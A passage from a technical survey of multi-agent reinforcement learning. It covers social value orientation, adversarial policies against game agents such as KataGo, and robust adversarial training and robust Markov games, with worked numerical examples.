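In this version, an agent with a positive target can still have a reason to harm others. Suppose an agent with a target of 45° receives a reward of 6 while the others average 10. The reward angle is 59°, and the agent can remove the penalty by reducing the others' average to 6. An agent with a target of 0° also has a reason to prevent others from earning, because any reward to them moves the angle away from zero. Papers usually call this setting "individualistic", although it is not purely selfish.

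Results from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine fast multi-agent games, fit this reading. The table shows total returns in five of them. The second column is for agents that learned only from their own rewards, with no penalty.

| Game | Own reward only | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
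| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |

In Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the other players. In Coop Mining, gold ore gives a larger reward than iron but requires agents to work together. Agents with a target of 0° did much worse in both games than agents that ignored each other's rewards. One would expect this if the 0° agents were averse to others' rewards, but it isn't proof, because the two sets of agents may have differed in other ways. Guo and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

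The angle needed for cooperation varied by game. In Coins, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. Based on these points alone, the weighted version predicts that an agent will leave the other's coins at angles above 26.6°, and returns did rise sharply between 22.5° and 45°. Harvest: Open and Clean Up needed much larger angles. In Clean Up, agents have to leave the apples and clean a river so that more apples can grow, and the benefit comes later and goes to everyone.

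High angles can also lead to very unequal results. McKee, Gemp and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play. In their version of the river game, populations in which every agent had a target of 90°, which meant leaving the rewards to others, earned an average total of 564. Most of these agents worked for the group, and a few collected nearly everything. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939 and divided it much more equally.

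Neither study tested negative angles. In McKee, Gemp and colleagues' games, agents could fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and selfish agents quickly learned not to use it. Under the weighted version, if one of four other players loses 50 points, their average falls by 12.5, so even an agent at −5° would have a reason to fire.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, paired people with agents in the game Coins. Agents with a target of 0° took coins of both colours, and their total return stayed near zero in training, since an equal mix of colours gives the two players nothing on average. Agents with a target of 45° learned to leave the other player's coins. Participants found the 45° agents warmer and preferred playing with them. Among the 0° agents, participants preferred one that acted at random half the time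 to one that played competently.

### Fairness, and returns an agent cannot see

A preference for equality can also produce aggression. An inequity-averse agent receives one penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that the first penalty gives an agent a reason to shoot others who take more, while the second encourages it to share the work. An agent that is behind can reduce its penalty by harming those ahead, as a spiteful agent would, but it loses this incentive once it has caught up.

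*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combined concern for others' returns with inequity aversion, a preference for equality. In a difficult two-player version of the river game, both agents cleaned the river in nine of ten training runs. With inequity aversion alone, both did so in two. When both agents maximised only their average reward, one did all the cleaning in every run.

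All these objectives require information about other agents' rewards, which agents outside a simulator rarely have. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In all three games they tested, the best version of this method produced higher total returns than ordinary selfish learning. It matched agents that saw the true rewards in two of the games, but did worse than them in the third, an apple-harvesting game, where the reward estimates were least accurate.

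The method relies on agents being rewarded for the same things. If they are not, an agent may try to help another by giving it something that does not increase the other's reward. The same estimates could also make an agent spiteful if the sign of the weight were reversed.

With language models, researchers can set the social value orientation angle in the prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) explained the concept to the models and gave each player an angle in Port of Mars, a game about surviving together in a shared habitat. Players with low angles pursued their own points and more often asked for more in trades than they offered. Because the prompt had told them what their angle meant, the result shows that the models could play an assigned role, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat others without one.

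## Training an agent to beat one fixed opponent

What an agent learns depends on both its reward and its training opponents. If the opponent never changes, the agent can learn to exploit that particular opponent's mistakes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting strategy an adversarial policy.

The attacker minimises the return of one frozen opponent, called the victim. It can make only the moves that the rules allow any player, so it cannot alter the victim's observations or disturb the environment directly. If $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy, the attacker looks for

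$$\pi_\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\pi_\alpha} J_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha), \qquad \pi_\nu \text{ fixed}.$$

Because the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the game reduces to a one-player problem, and the attacker can train with any standard single-agent algorithm. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent keeps changing, so a strategy that works at one point in training may fail later. Assuming a fixed victim is also realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

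### Beating a strong player and losing to a weak one

Suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The attacker's best response is always to play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A third player who always plays scissors loses to the victim on average but beats the attacker every time. Training doesn't correct this weakness because the attacker only plays against the victim.

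If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker gains 0.25 per round. This is the victim's exploitability, the amount by which its worst-case return falls below the value of the game, which is 0 here. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, so a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

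The researchers then replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of episodes but lost 78% of episodes to the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the runner's falls.

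### Two attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so better players might have been harder to exploit. One test of this used KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search checks the suggestions by exploring possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

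In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker from scratch against frozen versions of KataGo. The attacker first played an early, weaker version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. During its own search, the attacker used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

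The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and left stones scattered in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones.

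Wang and colleagues patched this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second attacker with a different strategy, the cyclic attack. This attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

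This attacker won every game against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched version at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Human amateurs beat both attackers. Yet a Go expert on the research team learned the cyclic strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgement of ring-shaped groups, which a person can exploit without memorising particular moves. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that networks learn rules of thumb for whether a group is safe, and that these fail for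 groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in the training games.

### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues restored much of its success by training it further against the improved network.

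Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks that had received over twice as much of this training. One new attacker won 91% of games against the strongest network of December 2023 at 512 visits. Its "gift attack", which was unrelated to rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

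KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The fall from 91% to 56% does not show that KataGo became safer, because the attacks and the amounts of search differed. A cyclic attacker had also beaten the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. That figure is not directly comparable with the 56% either, because the May network used 16 times as much search and faced a different attacker.

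### Repeated rounds, new architectures and varied opponents

Tseng and colleagues tried two more defences. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table compares these defences with the training on cyclic positions that Wang and colleagues tested, giving the attacker's win rate with the defender's visits in brackets.

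| Defence | Known attacker | Attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 network | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% (256) | 81% (512) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The defenders used more search visits against the new attackers, which should have made the defenders harder to beat, so the difference in visits does not explain the gap.

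The attacker that won 81% against the nine-round defender used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's entire training. It learned a cyclic attack even though it had never played any of the intermediate defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. Within the nine rounds, however, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Fixing each known attack took little computation, but the defender has to handle every variant, while the attacker needs only one that works.

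*ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers. In tests based on 24 games with circular patterns, it reduced the known cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the vision transformer's results show that such a reduction is weak evidence of how well the new network would resist an attacker trained against it.

Another option is to train against many opponents from the start. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two simple games by training new attackers against the resulting agents. In Laser Tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore an agent trained by self-play. They needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents. Each opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so this defence required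 81 times as much computation as self-play.

Attackers that kept training eventually outscored the agents trained with varied opponents, while their average results against the self-play agents got worse. After 50 million steps, self-play looked like the better defence, but Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against self-play agents may simply be less stable.

In their second game, Simple Push, only one player knows which of two landmarks is the target. Attackers succeeded only after the researchers let the players send messages that had no effect on the game. The messages gave the attacker another way to confuse the victim, though an ideal player would ignore them. Training the victim against two opponents protected it about as well as training it against 16, perhaps because the game has few distinct strategies.

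Gleave and colleagues had found another drawback of training against a single attacker. Their runner learned to beat the adversarial blocker about 90% of the time but forgot how to play against the normal one. Training against both blockers mostly fixed this. A new adversary still beat each retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, but it had to trip the runner to win, so the defence had stopped attacks that worked without physical contact.

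### Why beating a known attacker is not enough

A robust objective concerns the worst opponent in a set. Any particular attacker gives only an upper limit on the victim's return in that worst case:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} J_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \le J_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_{\text{known}}).$$

Training against the known attacker raises the defender's score against that attacker but may not improve its worst-case score. The score against any one attacker is only an upper bound on the worst-case score. An attacker trained against the finished defence usually gives a tighter bound, because it can adapt to the remaining weaknesses.

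Even a new attacker's failure is weak evidence that the defender is safe, because the attacker's training may have got stuck. The attacker that won 81% against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. The final attacker from the nine rounds, which trained for longer, won 42% against the same defender at 65,536 visits, so the first attacker's failure did not show that more search had made the defender safe.

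### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. According to its update log, version 1.17, released in July 2026, added support for transformer networks that are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The main training run began using them for self-play in August. The log contains no results from tests against newly trained attackers. KataGo's strength ratings come from games between its own networks, which would not reveal a weakness that all of them share.

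Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The size of the ring, the room inside it and the surrounding fights can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all. The results with the vision transformer also suggest that the change of architecture alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness. It is not known how often a newly trained attacker would beat the 2026 networks.

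### Attackers from a neutral third party

The attackers described so far were the victim's opponents. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used neutral agents as attackers instead. In the video game StarCraft II, the attackers were neutral units that moved around the map while the victims fought computer-controlled units. In a driving simulator, the attackers were other cars on the road.

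A bystander cannot simply maximise its own score in the victims' game, and it may not know the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded the attackers for events that tend to make victims fail, mainly damage and delay:

$$R_\alpha = \sum_j W_j R_j,$$

where $R_j$ measures progress towards one kind of failure and the designer chooses its weight $W_j$. Measuring this progress at every step requires a view of the whole environment, which bystanders may lack. The researchers instead trained a network to estimate each step's reward from the attackers' partial observations, so that the estimates over an episode added up to a score for whether the victims had failed.

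| Victims' task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Another comparison suggests that the victims did worse mainly because of what the extra units had learned, rather than simply because there were more units in the way, at least in the battle between teams of eight marines. Neutral attackers trained with an older type of reward lowered the victims' success rate there by about 20 percentage points, compared with 80 for those trained with the new reward. On a harder map, attackers trained with either reward lowered it by about 90 points, so the design of the reward mattered less where the victims' task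 was already difficult.

Retraining the victims against three fixed attackers raised their success under attack from 0% to 80% on one StarCraft map, but lowered their success without attackers from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a more elaborate defence designed for two-player zero-sum games, did better in the one-against-one battle, where the victim won 82% of the time under attack and 98% without. After Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed how many there were, the victim's success under attack fell to 38%. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from retraining the attackers.

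## Optimising for the worst case

With a worst-case objective, the designer fixes a set of opponents or environments in advance instead of relying on a single known attacker. The simplest case has one agent, whose model of its environment may be slightly wrong.

### One agent against an imagined nature

Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return an agent can get from state $s$ onwards. If the agent knows the environment's rules, this value satisfies the Bellman equation

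$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that follow. The robust Bellman equation replaces the single distribution $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, from which an imagined opponent, nature, picks the worst member:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

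Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 6 and 0, and the agent's model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average value is 6.8. Suppose also that nature can choose any distribution within a total-variation distance of 0.1 of the model, which means it can move up to 0.1 of probability between states. The most harmful change moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average falls to 5.8.

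This can change the agent's choice. Suppose a second action has the same immediate reward and always leads to a state worth 6.5. An ordinary agent takes the gamble, because 6.8 is more than 6.5. A robust agent takes the second action. Even if nature sends it to the worst state a tenth of the time, the second action is worth 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, which is more than the gamble is worth in its worst case.

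An agent can learn these values with a small change to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), robust Q-learning puts the minimum over $p$ into the target of each update, and it has exact worst-case guarantees in problems small enough for a table to hold every value.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a contamination set, in which nature controls the next state with probability $R$ and the next state follows the model otherwise. With $R = 0.1$, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 6.8 = 6.12. Contamination shrinks the future value of every action by the same factor and adds the same constant to all of them. A single agent therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that discounts the future more heavily,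 with a discount factor of $(1-R)\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $R$ is 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891.

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, which means that nature chooses separately for every state and action. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh et al., 2025) points out that finding the best robust policy can be NP-hard without this assumption. But rectangularity also lets nature choose the worst case in every state at once, whereas a real modelling error, such as a wrong friction value, might hurt in some states and help in others. If a robot falls with probability 0.01 per step, a total-variation radius of 0.1 lets nature raise this to 0.11 at every step, which reduces the robot's chance of staying up for 20 steps from 82% to 10%.

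### From H-infinity control to learned disturbances

Control engineers developed a related worst-case method, H-infinity control, which limits how much a system can amplify disturbances. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at time $t$ and $z_t$ the error that the controller should keep small. The squared H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio of the two:

$$\sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t \lVert z_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert w_t \rVert^2}.$$

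A limit on this ratio also protects against modelling errors. If a robot is heavier than its model assumes, the difference acts like an extra force that depends on the robot's motion. When the norm is at most $\kappa$, the system stays stable under any stable modelling error whose amplification is below $1/\kappa$.

Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a learning problem with two players. The controller minimises, and a "disturber" maximises, the total of

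$$\lVert z \rVert^2 - \kappa^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The disturber's force has no fixed limit, but its objective includes a penalty of $\kappa^2$ times the squared force. If $\kappa^2$ is too small, the problem has no solution. Suppose the controller leaves an error of $a$ and the disturber adds $w$ to maximise $(a+w)^2 - \kappa^2 w^2$. At $\kappa^2 = 2$, the best choice is $w = a$, which gives $2a^2$. At $\kappa^2 = 1.1$, it is $w = 10a$, which gives $11a^2$. At $\kappa^2 = 1$ or below, the disturber can always do better by pushing harder, so there is no maximum. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives a threshold of this kind for linear systems.

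Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and an ordinary one to swing up a 1 kg pendulum. The robust controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with 30 times as much friction, but the ordinary one could not. On the original pendulum, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks with a method called RARL. One network, the protagonist, controls a simulated robot. A second network, the adversary, applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as a walker's feet, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. This adversary faces a protagonist that keeps learning, unlike the attackers that trained against a frozen victim.

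RARL limits the strength of the adversary's forces instead of penalising their use. With a limit of zero, it reduces to ordinary training. With a very high limit, the adversary can always stop the protagonist from completing its task, so the protagonist learns little. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu et al., 2024) argues that random forces, though simpler to apply, ignore the robot's current state and so rarely produce the most damaging push.

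For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with ordinary training. The RARL policies performed better when mass and friction changed. They also had higher average rewards in four locomotion tasks without disturbances. The best policies from the two methods were closer in reward. RARL's best walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary walker, but its best hopper scored 3,590, compared with 3,614.

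A learned adversary, like the attackers trained against KataGo, may fail to find the worst case. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), worst-case disturbances within stated bounds made RARL's controllers unstable or greatly increased their losses. Neural networks with built-in stability guarantees remained stable under the same disturbances.

### Why alternating training can fail

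RARL trains its two networks in turns. It freezes the adversary while the protagonist learns for several iterations, then freezes the protagonist while the adversary learns. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can fail even in a system with one number as its state:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t.$$

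The controller chooses $u_t = -Kx_t$ and the adversary chooses $w_t = -Lx_t$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The controller minimises the total of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736w^2$, and the adversary maximises it.

In the first example, the controller starts at $K = -4.6$. Without a disturbance, $x$ shrinks by a factor of 0.63 per step, so the controller looks safe. But once the adversary starts to learn, it keeps raising $L$, because a larger $L$ always increases the total cost. The system is unstable when $L$ is above about 2.5.

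The second example starts with a stronger controller, $K = -6.6$, against which the adversary has a stable best response, $L = -2.56$. The adversary is then frozen while the controller learns. The frozen adversary incurs a penalty of about $13.6x^2$ per step for its disturbance, and because the game is zero-sum, the controller gains the same amount. At $K = -3$, the controller's own penalty is only $10x^2$, so it benefits from a large $x$. It keeps weakening its control until the system becomes unstable.

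Zhang and colleagues address this problem by retraining the adversary to its best response after every small update to the controller, so that the controller never has time to exploit a fixed adversary. They proved that this method reaches the equilibrium and keeps the system stable throughout training, provided the first controller can already withstand its worst-case adversary. The proof covers only linear systems with quadratic costs.

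Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) add in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Several methods therefore limit the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) introduced QARL, which makes the adversary more rational over the course of training. Training against an adversary that acts at random is close to ordinary training, while training against a fully rational one leads to the Nash equilibrium. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) uses a physical model of the system to bound the disturbances.

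Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, returned to the ratio in H-infinity control. Their adversary maximises the total cost divided by the total squared disturbance. Doubling its force quadruples the squared disturbance, so the ratio falls if the cost only triples. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost at every force level tested, including one beyond the training range. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Lee and Lee note that their method lacks the formal guarantee of H-infinity control, since it evaluates the ratio only for the learned adversary.

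### Making the adversary avoid hopeless states

An adversary that knocks a walking robot over again and again teaches it little about walking. RACER, a version of adversarial training from September 2026, tries to prevent this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, give the adversary the reward

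$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r_{\text{pro}} + R(s)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{pro}}$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the protagonist is to failure. For a walker, $R(s)$ rises when its torso drops below a set height. The adversary still gains by reducing the protagonist's reward, but loses some of that gain if it puts the robot in danger of falling.

With this term, the game is no longer zero-sum. RACER's adversary looks for disturbances that reduce the protagonist's reward without making the protagonist fall, so the protagonist trains against disturbances milder than the true worst case. Whether this makes it more robust is an empirical question.

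RACER also penalises disagreement between the two value networks that the underlying algorithm trains, scaling the penalty to the size of their estimates. The algorithm uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value, but adversarial disturbances can make the two estimates differ widely, and the lower one is then too pessimistic.

Wu and colleagues trained five agents per method on each of four simulated tasks. They then froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives average returns and standard deviations against these adversaries.

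| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the best average in all four tasks. With only five agents per method, none of its individual leads over RARL or QARL is large enough to rule out chance, but its consistency across tasks is better evidence of an advantage. In a separate test, the strength of the disagreement penalty had an irregular effect. Strengths of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 gave scores of 239, 264 and 205 in the walker task, which suggests a lot of noise.

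The comparison also does not show how much adversarial training helps under attack. The researchers included an ordinary agent, which scored 261 in the walker task, but they did not train an adversary against it. Its score comes from undisturbed play, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the other three.

### When each agent fears a different environment

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent needs no extra robust objective to protect it from its opponent. By the minimax theorem, its equilibrium policy already guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent. However, training may fail to reach the equilibrium, as KataGo's weaknesses show.

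In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose adversary falsifies what they observe. They proved that if the players can use everything they remember, the policies with the best worst case are exactly the ones that belong to some Nash equilibrium. The result holds for a given distribution of starting states, and in some games no single policy has the best worst case from every starting state.

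When the rules are uncertain, the robust version of a zero-sum game is not itself zero-sum, because each player plans for an environment that would suit the other. Take the three outcomes worth 10, 6 and 0 to player 1, and let player 2 receive the negative of each. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, player 1 plans for a shift in probability from 10 to 0, which gives an average of 5.8. Player 2 plans for the opposite shift, which gives it an average of −7.8. The two planned values add up to −2 instead of 0.

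A robust Markov game makes this explicit by giving each agent $i$ its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_i$. The agent's robust value under a joint policy $\pi$ is

$$V_i^{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_t r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* gave a Q-learning algorithm that converges to such an equilibrium under certain conditions. However, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) proved in *Roping in Uncertainty* that computing a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a two-player zero-sum game with a single move and uncertain rewards. The problem is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, for which researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm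 exists.

McMahan and colleagues also found an exception. They showed that a robust game is equivalent to an ordinary game in which each agent incurs a penalty that depends on the agents' policies. If a robust game is two-player and zero-sum, and the penalty splits into one part for each player, the equivalent game is also zero-sum and an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Some common uncertainty sets meet this condition, including those that limit the total error in the rewards or the largest single error.

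Researchers often settle for a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part. No agent can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator. In the earlier Chicken example, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who yields. Each player then averages 2.5, halfway between the aggressor's 4 and the yielding player's 1. A player who ignored the coin would average 2, whether it always attacked or always yielded. In the robust version, each agent compares its worst-case returns instead of its averages.

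### How much data a robust equilibrium needs

Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. An algorithm that must sample every joint action in every state soon becomes impractical as agents are added. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency. Algorithms for ordinary Markov games avoid it by letting each agent learn from its own actions and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

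Robust games make this harder because the result can depend on whether an algorithm takes the worst case before or after averaging over the other agents' actions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with two states, worth 0 and 1, and a total-variation radius of 0.5. The other agents are equally likely to choose an action that leads to the first state or one that leads to the second. Taking the worst case for each action gives values of 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Averaging over the actions first gives each state a probability of 0.5. The radius then allows all the probability to move to the first state, so the worst-case value is 0.

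An agent therefore cannot estimate its robust value from one observed next state at a time. Wang's algorithm draws a joint action, samples one batch of next states that could follow it, and uses that batch to calculate every agent's worst case. The average error is at most the gap between the best and worst next states divided by $2\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the batch size. If the gap is 10, a batch of 100 keeps this error to 0.5 or less, regardless of the number of states.

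Two earlier approaches changed the uncertainty set instead. Contamination sets avoid the problem because their worst case is a weighted sum, which gives the same answer before and after averaging. "Fictitious" sets are defined to average over the other agents' actions first. They are more pessimistic, giving 0 instead of 0.25 in Wang's example. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extended fictitious sets to games with very large or infinite state spaces, in which $d$ numerical features describe each agent's situation and action.

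The table gives upper bounds on the number of samples needed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$, $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$, and $H$ is the number of steps. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and the reciprocal of the uncertainty set's size. All the bounds assume a simulator that can start from any state.

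| Uncertainty set | Source | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Earlier work | $S H^3 D \prod_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ |
| Total variation | Wang | $S A_* H^5 D^4 / \varepsilon^4$ |
| Contamination | *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* | $S H^3 D \sum_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ |
| Fictitious total variation, $d$ features | Gai and Shi | $H^9 d^3 / \varepsilon^4$ |

In a game with ten agents, five actions each, 100 states, ten steps, $D = 10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. For an error of 1, Wang's bound is about $5 \times 10^{11}$ samples, compared with $10^{13}$ for the earlier bound. For an error of 0.1, the earlier bound is lower, at about $10^{15}$ against $5 \times 10^{15}$. Wang's bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it is an improvement only when there are many agents or the required accuracy is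 modest. The contamination bound for an error of 1 is only $5 \times 10^7$.

Learning may be impossible without a simulator. Under a total-variation uncertainty set, the worst case can include states that never occur in the real environment, so agents that learn only by playing cannot find out what those states are worth. Farhat and colleagues constructed a game in which every algorithm's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes. When this problem does not arise, their algorithm approaches a robust equilibrium, but its bound still grows with the number of joint actions. Gai and Shi avoid both problems by letting the agents collect data in altered environments within the uncertainty set, which requires someone to be able to alter the environment.

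### CVaR, regret and averages

A designer who finds the strict worst case too extreme has several alternatives. Suppose an agent must choose among three policies before meeting one of three opponents. The opponent is easy 80% of the time, strong 15% of the time, and almost unbeatable 5% of the time.

| Policy | Easy | Strong | Almost unbeatable | Average | CVaR at 20% | Worst return | Largest regret |
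|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Balanced | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1 | 7 |

The bold policy has the highest average return. The cautious policy has the highest worst-case return, but it gives up five points or more against the easy opponent to gain one against an opponent that almost nobody can beat. The balanced policy has the highest CVaR, which here is the mean of the worst 20% of cases.

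Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return available against the same opponent. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

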